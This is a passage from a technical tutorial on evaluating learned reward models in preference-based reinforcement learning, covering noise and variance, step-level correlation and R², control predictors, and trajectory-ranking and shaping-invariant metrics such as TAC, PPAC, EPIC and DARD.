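The derivation treats the error as a random draw at every step, but a trained network is a fixed function that returns the same reward, with the same error, whenever it is given the same state and action. The 99% is therefore the share of correct rankings across many different pairs. The network ranks any one pair the same way every time, correctly or incorrectly, until further training changes it.

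Repeated states also weaken the cancellation. Suppose a walking robot repeats a 20-step gait exactly five times in a 100-step trajectory. Each error then counts five times in the return, which leaves only 20 independent errors to average over. In general, if every state-action pair occurs $k$ times, the argument of $\Phi$ shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, and with $k = 5$ accuracy falls from 99% to 85%. Standing still weakens the cancellation further. If a robot arm holds one position for half of its 100 steps, the error for that position counts 50 times. With $s = 0.3$, this typically shifts the return by 15, more than the true difference of 10.

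The distinction between fresh and fixed errors also affects policy training. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) analyse REINFORCE, a method that runs the policy several times and makes the actions in high-return runs more probable. They prove that adding an independent error with mean zero to the rewards leaves the average update unchanged. It only makes individual updates more variable, and more runs reduce this effect. A systematic error generally changes the average update, and no number of runs removes the change. The errors of a reward network are systematic, since more runs through the same states reproduce them, and a policy can learn to visit the states that the network overrates more often.

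Research on training language models with automatic checkers, which mark a finished answer right or wrong, also distinguishes random from systematic errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines an error as random if, given whether the answer is truly correct, it doesn't depend on the question or the answer. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. With random errors, the useful part of the training signal is multiplied by $J$, which is one minus the sum of the rate at which wrong answers are accepted and the rate at which correct ones are rejected. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones has $J = 0.5$. According to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training then takes roughly twice as many steps but reaches the same final performance, which in principle is unaffected by random errors for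 any positive $J$. Systematic errors have less predictable effects. In the controlled experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), they delayed training, stopped its progress early or made it collapse, depending on the type of error. These results concern a yes-or-no reward for a whole answer, so the factor of two doesn't carry over to step rewards in robot control, but they show why the size of an average error is a poor guide to its effect.

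### Four meanings of noise and variance

Researchers use "noise" and "variance" for at least four properties of reward learning, and a reward model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Property | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation along a trajectory | The time step | The model and the trajectory |
| Disagreement between models | The ensemble member or the training update | The state-action pair |
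| Wrong preference labels | Whether the judge's answer is correct | No reward model is involved |
| Spread of predicted returns | The trajectory or answer sampled from a policy | The model and the policy |

#### Fluctuation along a trajectory

People usually call a reward model noisy when its predicted rewards form a jagged curve. Wang and colleagues, for instance, describe the reward curves of some methods as noisy or highly variable even where the models may capture preferences between trajectories. But a smooth curve can also be wrong. In the door example, the true rewards were 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and the faulty model predicted 2, 2, 1, 0, 0. Both sequences have the same variance and equally small jumps, yet their correlation is −1. If a model gave every step of a trajectory that trajectory's true average reward, its predictions would not fluctuate within a trajectory and would rank all trajectories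 perfectly, but they would not show which steps were good.

#### Disagreement between models

PEBBLE trains three reward networks and keeps updating them, so a single step can have several predicted rewards, one from each network after each update. If the networks' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging the three predictions reduces it to 0.17, but averaging doesn't remove errors that all three networks share.

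Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, measured how much predicted rewards vary between updates of the reward network. Their method, REED, also trains the network to predict an internal representation of the next state from the current state and action. This task needs no labels, so the network can learn from every step in the replay buffer. They calculated the variance of each step's predicted reward across successive updates, on two simulated walking tasks with ten random seeds each. When labels were scarce, the rewards varied less with REED than with ordinary PEBBLE. With 500 or more labels, there was little difference.

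Metcalf and colleagues expected steadier rewards to produce better policies, because the agent would not have to keep adapting to a changing reward. They present stability as a partial explanation of REED's advantage, and their results support this. They score policies by the return relative to an agent with the true reward, averaged over training. On the four-legged walking task with 500 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.56 and REED 1.10, even though their rewards hardly differed in stability at that point. In another experiment, they froze the finished reward models and trained new policies on them, which removes all variation between updates. The policies trained on REED's rewards were still better, so the rewards themselves must have improved in some way.

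Stable rewards can still be wrong, because a network can repeat the same mistake after every update. Some of the variation between updates can also be harmless. The rewards' offset can drift because the labels don't determine it, and the same is true of their scale if the judge makes no errors.

Disagreement between the three networks can help choose queries, but the usual measure of it can miss errors in the step rewards. Metcalf and colleagues ask the judge to compare the pairs on which the networks' predicted preferences vary most. If the three networks had learned the three reward functions in the reach-and-grasp example, their rewards for a grasp would range from −3 to 2. Yet they would all predict the same preference on any pair where each trajectory has as many reaches as grasps, so the measured disagreement would be zero.

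#### Wrong preference labels

Label noise is already in the training data before a reward model is trained. Metcalf and colleagues report that PEBBLE with 2,000 labels scored 0.94 on the four-legged walking task when all labels were correct and 0.55 when the judge flipped 10% of them. One version of REED fell further, from 1.3 to 0.47, so its additional task did not protect it from wrong labels in this case.

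*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect flipped labels by their loss. Suppose the loss on correctly labelled pairs is never above 0.1. The model then gives the correct answer a probability of at least 90%, so flipping the label would raise the loss to at least 2.35. RIME leaves out labels whose loss is above a threshold of this kind and reverses those whose loss is extremely high. The threshold is more lenient early in training, because unfamiliar behaviour can also produce high losses. The filter uses only the predicted returns, so it cannot detect misplaced step rewards.

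Some labeling errors are systematic rather than random. The short-sighted judge in these experiments multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step further back from the end of the segment, so in a 50-step segment the first step counts for less than 1% of the last. Random flips tend to average out with more labels, but this bias remains, and the model learns to neglect early steps. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), a simulated judge perturbs the labels in five ways at once, including short-sightedness and declaring close pairs equal. The resulting reward models deviated substantially from the error-free reference, but because the faults were combined, we can't tell which of them were responsible.

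#### Spread of predicted returns

A large variance can also be desirable. Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to answers sampled from one language model for one prompt. In robot control, the counterpart would be the variance of predicted returns across attempts by one policy. Policy gradient methods make answers with above-average scores more probable. If all the likely answers have almost the same score, training changes the model slowly, even if the scores rank the answers correctly.

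The paper proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the reward variance to the power of $-1/3$, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the bound. This result applies to both the true reward and the reward used for training, however accurate the reward model is.

To test this, Razin and colleagues took their ground-truth reward and compressed the differences between answers without changing their order. The compressed reward was still perfectly accurate, but its variance on a common scale was 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 on that scale, and ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly. The researchers then used each reward to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more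 slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the ordinary models also worked better than the uncompressed ground truth, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the true reward under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could fall.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative sign is partly due to the deliberately compressed reward, and the correlations rest on only a handful of reward models, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The advantage of a large variance is also specific to gradient training. If one samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters, and a perfectly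 accurate reward model is always optimal.

Errors can also increase this variance. In the 100-step example, independent errors add $Ts^2 = 9$ to the variance of the predicted returns while making the ranking less reliable. Razin and colleagues observed a similar problem among four public reward models. For every language model they trained, the reward model with the largest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly because that reward model was inaccurate.

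## Computing correlation and R² along a trajectory

In the 100-step example above, a reward model ranked 99% of trajectory pairs correctly, even though its step rewards correlated with the true ones at only 0.32. An experimenter who uses a scripted judge can check the step rewards directly.

1. Freeze the trained reward model and collect trajectories it did not train on, from early, middle and late stages of the policy's training.
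2. At every step, record the true reward $r_t$ and the predicted reward $\hat r_t$ for the same state and action.
3. Put the two series on a common scale, or choose a measure that doesn't need one.
4. Compute the correlation inside each trajectory, then average over trajectories.
5. Repeat the calculation with trivial substitutes for the reward model, such as a reward that simply rises with time.
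6. Compute trajectory-level accuracy on the same trajectories and report it beside the correlation.
7. Resample the trajectories to see how uncertain the results are.

Correlation and R² describe only the behaviour in the chosen trajectories. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a model to predict rewards from images, tested whether the model ordered pairs of observations correctly. Accuracy was above 80% when the true rewards, on a normalised scale, differed by 0.06 to 0.7. It fell for larger differences, which should have been easier. The paper attributes this to the expert policies in the data, which switched to random actions once they had solved the task.

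The true reward in step 2 must be the one the judge used, which isn't always the environment's own. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each of several judges, who weight components such as forward speed and energy cost differently. Each model should be compared with its own judge's weighted sum.

### Four measures and a five-step example

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the predictions follow a rising straight line when plotted against the true rewards. With $\bar r$ and $\bar{\hat r}$ for the averages of the two series over a trajectory, it is

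$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r)(\hat r_t - \bar{\hat r})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat r_t - \bar{\hat r})^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, with 1 for the lowest reward in the series, 2 for the next, and the average rank for ties. It equals 1 whenever the predictions put the steps in the same order as the true rewards, even if the gaps between steps differ.

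Raw R² compares the prediction errors with the variation in the true rewards:

$$R^2_{\text{raw}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r)^2}.$$

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average true reward at every step, and negative when the total squared error is larger than that average would give. Fitted R² first replaces $\hat r_t$ with $a\hat r_t + c$, using the $a$ and $c$ that minimize the squared error, and it always equals $\rho^2$.

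Suppose the true rewards in a five-step trajectory are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model predicts 2, 0, 3, 1, 4. Both series sum to 10, so the model predicts the return exactly. The products of the deviations from the mean sum to 5, and the squared deviations sum to 10 in each series, so the correlation is 5/10 = 0.5. The squared errors also sum to 10, so raw R² is 0. The best rescaling is $0.5\hat r_t + 1$, which reduces the sum of squared errors to 7.5 and gives a fitted R² of 0.25. The table shows other predictions for the same true rewards.

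| Predictions | Pearson | Spearman | Raw R² | Fitted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 3, 1, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 | 1 | 1 | −344.5 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 | 0.75 | 1 | −128.6 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the predicted rewards are ten times the true rewards plus five. If every attempt lasts equally long, an agent trained on these predictions would learn the same behaviour as one trained on the true rewards, yet raw R² is very low. In the third row, the credit is exactly backwards, but fitted R² is perfect because the best rescaling has a negative slope. Reports of fitted R² should therefore include the sign of the correlation.

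A short calculation splits raw R² into three terms. If $s_r$ and $s_{\hat r}$ are the standard deviations of the two series,

$$R^2_{\text{raw}} = \rho^2 - \left(\rho - \frac{s_{\hat r}}{s_r}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{\hat r} - \bar r}{s_r}\right)^2.$$

The first term is the fitted R², the second is a penalty for the wrong spread, and the third is a penalty for the wrong average. In the second row of the table, the spread is ten times too large, for a penalty of 81, and the average is 25 instead of 2, for a penalty of 264.5. Since the comparisons often leave the level and scale of the rewards undetermined, both penalties may reflect only the convention the training method used to set them.

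### Normalisation

To standardise a series, subtract its average and divide by its standard deviation. If one does this to both series on the same steps, the averages agree, the ratio of the spreads is 1, and the formula above reduces to

$$R^2_{\text{raw}} = \rho^2 - (\rho - 1)^2 = 2\rho - 1.$$

When predicted and true rewards are both standardised on the steps being compared, raw R² contains no information beyond the correlation. It is also easy to misread, since a value of 0 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and uncorrelated predictions score −1. The lowest possible value is −3, for a correlation of −1. Wang and colleagues report −4.72 for one baseline in PRIMT, so they can't have standardised both series on those steps. Standardising with the statistics of a larger set of steps, such as the whole replay buffer, removes this floor, because the predicted and true rewards can still differ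 in mean and spread within a single trajectory.

Another common choice is min-max scaling, which rescales each series so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The result depends on these two extremes. With the predictions 0, 1, 2, 3, 40, the final spike squeezes the other four into the range from 0 to 0.075, and R² is −0.13, whereas standardising gives 0.50. R² also has no lower bound after min-max scaling. If the true reward is 0 for 99 steps and 1 at the last, and the model predicts 1 for 99 steps and 0 at the last, the squared error is 1 at every step while the variance of the true reward is only 0.0099, so R² is −100. Standardising the same two series gives −3.

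For these reasons, the signed correlation is the better main figure to report. Raw R² is also useful when the scale of the predictions is meaningful, for instance because the experimenter fitted one offset and one scale on other trajectories and then kept them fixed. Raw R² can then show that the model overrates some whole trajectories, which the correlation within each trajectory cannot.

### Pooled and within-trajectory results

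With many trajectories, one can compute the correlation within each and average the results, or pool all the steps and compute a single correlation. The two results can differ greatly. The variance of the true reward over all steps is the sum of the variance between trajectories, due to differences in their average reward, and the variance within them. Suppose that 81% of the variance lies between trajectories, as it might in a collection that includes both a beginner's failures and an expert's successes. A model that predicts each trajectory's average reward at every step can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a trajectory, but its pooled correlation is still $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$.

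In general, let $b$ be the share of the true reward's variance that lies between trajectories and $\hat b$ the same share for the predictions. For trajectories of equal length,

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{b\,\hat b}\;\rho_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b)(1-\hat b)}\;\rho_{\text{within}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the trajectory averages and $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation of the deviations from them. With $b = 0.81$, the formula gives the following results for some artificial reward models.

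| Predicted reward of a step | Pooled correlation | Within-trajectory correlation | Trajectory-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The trajectory's average true reward | 0.90 | undefined | 100% |
| The trajectory's true rewards in random order | 0.81 | about 0 | 100% |
| The true reward, mirrored around the trajectory's average | 0.62 | −1 | 100% |
| The true reward minus the trajectory's average | 0.44 | 1 | none, as all returns tie |

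The mirrored model gives its highest rewards to the worst steps of every attempt, yet its pooled correlation is 0.62, which many readers would consider a fair result. The model in the last row fails in the opposite way. Its rewards have the right shape within every trajectory but don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones, so trajectory-level accuracy should be reported alongside the within-trajectory figure.

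Pooling over tasks causes the same problem. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for learned simulators, correlates the success rates that result from different reward designs. It warns that pooling can mix differences between tasks with differences within them, and that including high-performing baselines can strengthen the correlation, so it also reports a coefficient for each task.

Within-trajectory tests are also harder because two observations from the same trajectory often have similar true rewards. *Rewarding DINO* adds a within-trajectory test using Kendall's tau, which is the share of observation pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order.

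Averaging the correlations gives each trajectory the same weight, including those in which the true reward hardly changes and the correlation is mostly due to chance. Alternatively, one can subtract each trajectory's average from both series and correlate all the deviations together, as in $\rho_{\text{within}}$. This gives more weight to trajectories with large swings in reward. Both methods are defensible, but averaging fitted R² is not, at least for short trajectories, because predictions in random order still have an average squared correlation of $1/(T-1)$ over $T$ steps. For five steps this is 0.25, the same as the fitted R² in the worked example.

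### Control predictors

A correlation means little without a useless predictor's score on the same trajectories for comparison. The most revealing control is a clock, a predicted reward that equals the time step. In many manipulation tasks the true reward grows as the arm makes progress, so anything else that grows will correlate with it. The clock has a correlation of 1 with the true rewards 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, so the model in the worked example did worse than the clock. For the rewards 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 from the first door example, the clock's correlation is 0.95.

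Research on rewards for robot videos often has no true step rewards, so it compares predicted rewards with elapsed time, usually through the Value-Order Correlation. *Robometer* (2026) computes this as the Pearson correlation between each frame's predicted reward and its time step, so a reward that only counted time steps would score 1. *Robometer* also checks whether the final predicted rewards rank failed, suboptimal and successful attempts correctly, which such a reward could do only by chance.

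Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found this danger in practice when they tested three reward models on real robots. One of them, ReWind, learns from successful videos by predicting the fraction of the video that has passed, so it is trained to track elapsed time, although it also learns to give zero reward to artificially corrupted videos. In one test, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate. The predicted rewards of ReWind and of GVL, which queries a general vision-language model, kept rising through the spill. Tian and colleagues therefore added up the step rewards of each attempt and compared the resulting order with human scores. They compared only attempts at the same task and left out ties. The three models matched the human order for 72% to 77% of pairs when picking and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for tool use.

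When the true step rewards are available, one can remove the effect of time from both series. Write $\rho_{rt}$ and $\rho_{\hat r t}$ for their correlations with the time step. The partial correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \frac{\rho - \rho_{rt}\,\rho_{\hat r t}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{rt}^2)(1-\rho_{\hat r t}^2)}}.$$

If the predicted and true rewards each have a correlation of 0.9 with time and 0.85 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for time is 0.21, so most of the apparent agreement came from a shared upward trend. This correction removes only a straight-line trend, so failed attempts, in which the object slips and the true reward drops again, are still the most informative test.

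A constant prediction is the control for R². Its correlation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, and its raw R² is $-\big((c - \bar r)/s_r\big)^2$ for a constant $c$, which is 0 only if $c$ equals the trajectory's average reward. In the collection with 81% of the variance between trajectories, predicting the overall average everywhere gives a pooled R² of 0 but an R² of about −4.3 within a typical trajectory. So a within-trajectory R² can be negative entirely because the predictions are too high or too low on average for that trajectory.

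The third control shuffles the model's predictions within each trajectory. This leaves every undiscounted return unchanged, and therefore trajectory-level accuracy too, but removes any credit for the right steps. The difference between the original and shuffled correlations shows how much of the correlation depends on where the model places the rewards. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Video Summaries* (2019) used a similar control for programs that rate the importance of video frames. It generated 100 random score sequences for each video and averaged their correlations with the human ratings.

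Shuffling also shows how far the correlation can stray from zero by chance. Over $T$ steps, the standard deviation of the shuffled correlation is $1/\sqrt{T-1}$, or 0.5 for five steps and 0.1 for a hundred. The value of 0.1 is too low for real reward curves, because two smooth curves easily line up by chance. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9 in both series, the standard deviation over a hundred steps is about 0.3. A fairer control for smooth curves shifts all the predictions by the same random number of steps and wraps those that pass the end around to the beginning. This preserves the predicted return and most of the smoothness.

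### Sparse rewards and time lags

Suppose the true reward is 1 on the last of 100 steps, when the door opens, and 0 before that. Suppose also that the model's highest prediction is on the last step and that its other predictions differ from one another by tiny random amounts. The Pearson correlation is close to 1, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.17, because the true ranks of the other 99 steps are tied while their predicted ranks run from 1 to 99. The clock, which only counts steps, also scores 0.17, so the Spearman correlation can't distinguish it from an almost perfect model on this trajectory.

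In a failed attempt, the true reward is 0 throughout, so neither correlation is defined. If half the attempts fail, an average over the rest does not measure the rewards that the model predicts in failed attempts. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024), which tests metrics for generated images, sets the Spearman correlation to 0 when all the scores in a set are identical. This convention is reasonable when the predictions are constant, but when the true rewards are constant, it gives 0 both to a model that correctly predicts no change and to one that predicts large rewards at random.

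When the true reward is constant along a trajectory, correlation is undefined, so it is better to use another measure. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) trains a robot to keep an open cup away from a laptop. For the open cup, it reports the mean squared error, the Spearman correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the predictions identify where the true cost is high. For a closed cup, the true cost is zero everywhere, so it reports only the squared error. Squared error is meaningful only if the predictions are on the same scale as the true rewards. If the reward model's offset is arbitrary, one can instead pool the steps of successful and failed attempts and check whether the truly rewarded steps have the highest predictions. If one step in a hundred is rewarded, random predictions have an average precision of about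 1%, so scores should be compared with that baseline.

Small shifts in time can also sharply lower a correlation. If the model predicts its single reward two steps before the door opens, the correlation over 100 steps is −0.01, the same as if it had predicted the reward fifty steps too early. For a walking robot whose true reward follows a sine wave with each 20-step stride, predictions that have the right shape but come two steps late have a correlation of 0.81. The correlation falls to 0 at five steps late and −1 at ten. An indexing error can cause such a shift, since some programs label the reward for the action at step $t$ as $r_{t+1}$.

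Computing the correlation between $r_t$ and $\hat r_{t+k}$ for a range of lags $k$ can reveal such shifts. The correlation at lag 0 should be reported together with the highest correlation and its lag. Even a useless model will have a high correlation at the best of 21 lags, so the controls need the same search. A timing error can be harmful even if the correlation is high at a short lag, because an agent may be able to collect an early reward without opening the door.

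### Uncertainty

Twenty trajectories of 100 steps contain 2,000 steps but far fewer than 2,000 independent observations. If the correlations of single trajectories have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean is $0.3/\sqrt{20} = 0.067$, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.13. The textbook formula for 2,000 independent steps would give ±0.03.

The remedy is to resample whole trajectories. One draws 20 trajectories at random with replacement from the original 20, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the average. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. For trajectory-level accuracy, one should also redraw the trajectories and then rebuild the pairs, because each trajectory appears in 19 of the 190 pairs. These intervals don't account for randomness in training. Another reward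 model trained on the same labels from a different random start might spread the credit differently, and one would have to train several to measure by how much.

### Coefficients that use only the order of returns

Many published evaluations never look at single steps. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how well a reward function's ordering of trajectories agrees with a person's. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

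$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ pairs are in the same order under both, $Q$ are in opposite orders, $X_0$ are tied only under the reward function and $Y_0$ only for the person. In the paper's example, a reward function gives a return of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer to stay parked. The other five of the six pairs agree, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

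Without ties, TAC is twice the trajectory-level accuracy minus one. The second ordering can come from a known reward function instead of a person. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that, on trajectories met during training, PEBBLE's learned rewards had a TAC with the true reward of 0.88 on a running task, 0.47 on a walking task and 0.35 on a humanoid standing task. These values mean that about 94%, 73% and 68% of pairs were in the right order.

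TAC has advantages for choosing between reward functions. It can be computed without the true reward, and multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change it. Potential shaping doesn't change it either, provided the compared trajectories have the same distribution of starting states and continue indefinitely. Shaping can change step correlations, however. The shaped door rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 have a correlation of −1 with the true rewards 0, 0, 0, 3. A metric called EPIC therefore removes shaping before computing a correlation. In a later paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen TAC scores and 20% if not, though with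 five or six people in each group the size of the difference is very uncertain.

How many comparisons TAC needs depends on the task. In a small grid world, the 2025 paper found that TAC scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether TAC could predict which reward functions would produce preferred driving in a racing game. With 400 preferences available, it found TAC reliable only above a certain number of preferences, and its experiments had collected at most 40.

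Easy comparisons also limit TAC. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026), propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which ranks a whole series of policies. The method starts with pairs of trajectories, one from an expert and one from a weaker policy. It imitates the weaker policy, estimates from the expert's behaviour how valuable each action is, and uses these estimates to improve the imitation in small stages until it matches the expert. In theory each stage is better than the one before, so the correct ranking is known without a true reward. The candidate reward model then scores attempts by every policy in the series. PPAC is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking of the policies and the correct one, averaged over starting states.

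The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and a grid world in which the agent fetches a key to open a door. Some of the candidate reward functions added a bonus for an unrelated goal, such as visiting a particular square.

| Reward function | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, key and door | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
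| Small unrelated bonus | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large unrelated bonus | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (key and door) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

TAC was perfect for four rewards of very different quality because every comparison was between an expert and a mediocre policy, and even the large bonus didn't reverse that order. This result reflects the choice of pairs as much as TAC itself, which might well have separated the four rewards on comparisons between more similar policies. With few trajectories, PPAC's estimated action values become unreliable, and the series may no longer improve at every stage. Wang and colleagues also caution that a high score is evidence of a reward model's quality only on the kinds of behaviour that the trajectories cover.

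Neither coefficient can detect misplaced credit if the order of the returns stays the same. Muslimani, Du and colleagues analyse a version of TAC that practitioners can train on directly. They prove that, in the limit where the loss matches TAC exactly and the labels contain no errors, the best solutions are all the reward functions that order every labelled pair correctly, wherever in the trajectory they put the reward. Discounting makes the coefficients slightly sensitive to placement, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward that moves 50 steps later counts about 40% less. But the shift affects the score only if it changes which trajectory, or which policy, ranks higher.

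## Choosing the ground truth: reward, advantage or progress

A low correlation between predicted and true rewards shows wrong step-level credit only if the true reward is the right comparison. In a simulated task called Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) compared the task's true reward with a version with potential shaping added. The two had a correlation of only 0.18 over steps with random actions, yet agents trained on the shaped version earned more true reward per attempt (12.0) than agents trained on the true reward itself (9.6). A reward model that had learned the shaped version would correlate poorly with the true reward step by step and still train good policies.

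There are two reasons besides shaping to doubt that the true reward is the right target. If a judge compares trajectories without adding up their rewards, a model trained on those judgments won't necessarily learn the rewards. Also, many models for robots predict progress through a task, which is closer to a value than to a reward.

### EPIC: removing shaping before the correlation

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which strips the shaping from two reward functions and then correlates what is left. It takes rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state, and replaces each one with

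$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')].$$

The capital letters inside the averages stand for independent random states and actions. The formula starts with the step's reward, adds $\gamma$ times the average reward for leaving the new state, subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state, and subtracts $\gamma$ times the overall average reward.

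Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ changes all four terms. If $m$ is the average potential, the changes add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + \gamma[\gamma m - \Phi(s')] - [\gamma m - \Phi(s)] - \gamma[\gamma m - m] = 0.$$

The earlier door example illustrates the cancellation. The true rewards were 0, 0, 0, 3 and the shaped rewards were 1, 1, 1, 0, with $\gamma = 1$. If the five states are equally likely in the averages and entering the open state from any other state has a true reward of 3, the overall average reward is 0.48.

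| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Average shaped reward, leaving old state | Average shaped reward, leaving new state | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to near the handle | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.48 |
| Near to touching | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.48 |
| Touching to gripping | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.48 |
| Gripping to open | 3 | 0 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 1.92 |

The true rewards give the same last column, so the correlation rises from −1 before the correction to 1 after it. EPIC's second stage converts the correlation $\rho$ into the Pearson distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect disagreement. This distance is a *pseudometric*. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a pseudometric can be zero between functions that differ numerically, which suits rewards that lead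 to the same optimal policies.

Correlating returns instead of step rewards would not reliably avoid the problem, because shaping changes the return by an amount that depends on the starting state. Gleave and colleagues compared two equivalent reward functions in a task where the agent moves along a line towards the origin. The distance based on returns was 0.56, while the EPIC distance was correctly almost zero.

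The formula removes shaping only if the shaping uses the same discount as the formula. If a model has learned the undiscounted shaping in the door example and EPIC uses the agent's discount of 0.99, $0.01(\Phi(s') - m)$ remains in each reward. The correlation over the four steps is still above 0.9999, even though, as noted earlier, this model provides no incentive to open the door once the arm has gripped the handle.

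This is compatible with Gleave and colleagues' guarantee. Using the wrong reward reduces the true return by at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ times the EPIC distance, where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ is a limit on how many times more often the optimal policies make any transition than it occurs in the test data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $16/(1-\gamma)$ is 1,600, so the guarantee allows a large loss even when the distance is small.

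### Which transitions to compare

The transitions supply both the random states and actions in EPIC's averages and the steps over which it computes the correlation. Gleave and colleagues tested the effect in a maze with a reward function called Mirage. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst rewards in the study.

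| Steps in the comparison | EPIC distance of Mirage | Corresponding correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 | 0.999 |
| Expert | 0.00005 | nearly 1 |
| Mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.68 |

Only the mixture reached the spot often enough to expose the error. For the reward model that Gleave and colleagues trained on preferences, the choice of transitions mattered much less. Its distance from the true reward ranged from 0.057 to 0.100 (correlations of 0.98 to 0.99), and agents trained on it performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. They recommend using a broad range of plausible transitions.

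EPIC's averages also include implausible steps, because EPIC pairs states at random. In the door example, they include the reward for jumping from the start straight to the open door. A reward written as a formula gives a sensible value for such a jump, but a network may not, because it has never trained on anything like it. Wulfe and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a reward that equals a shaped version of the true one on every possible step and returns random noise on impossible steps. In Bouncing Balls, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, although agents can never encounter the difference.

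Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,X)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(X,A,Y)].$$

Here $X$ is a state that the agent could reach from $s$ in one step, and $Y$ is a state that it could reach from $s'$ in one step. The last term still pairs states that may not follow one another, but they are usually close together. DARD gave the noisy reward a distance of zero.

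Wulfe and colleagues also compared learned rewards in Reacher, a task where a simulated arm moves its tip to a target. One network learned from single steps labeled with shaped rewards, and another learned from preferences.

| Reward model in Reacher | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from step labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
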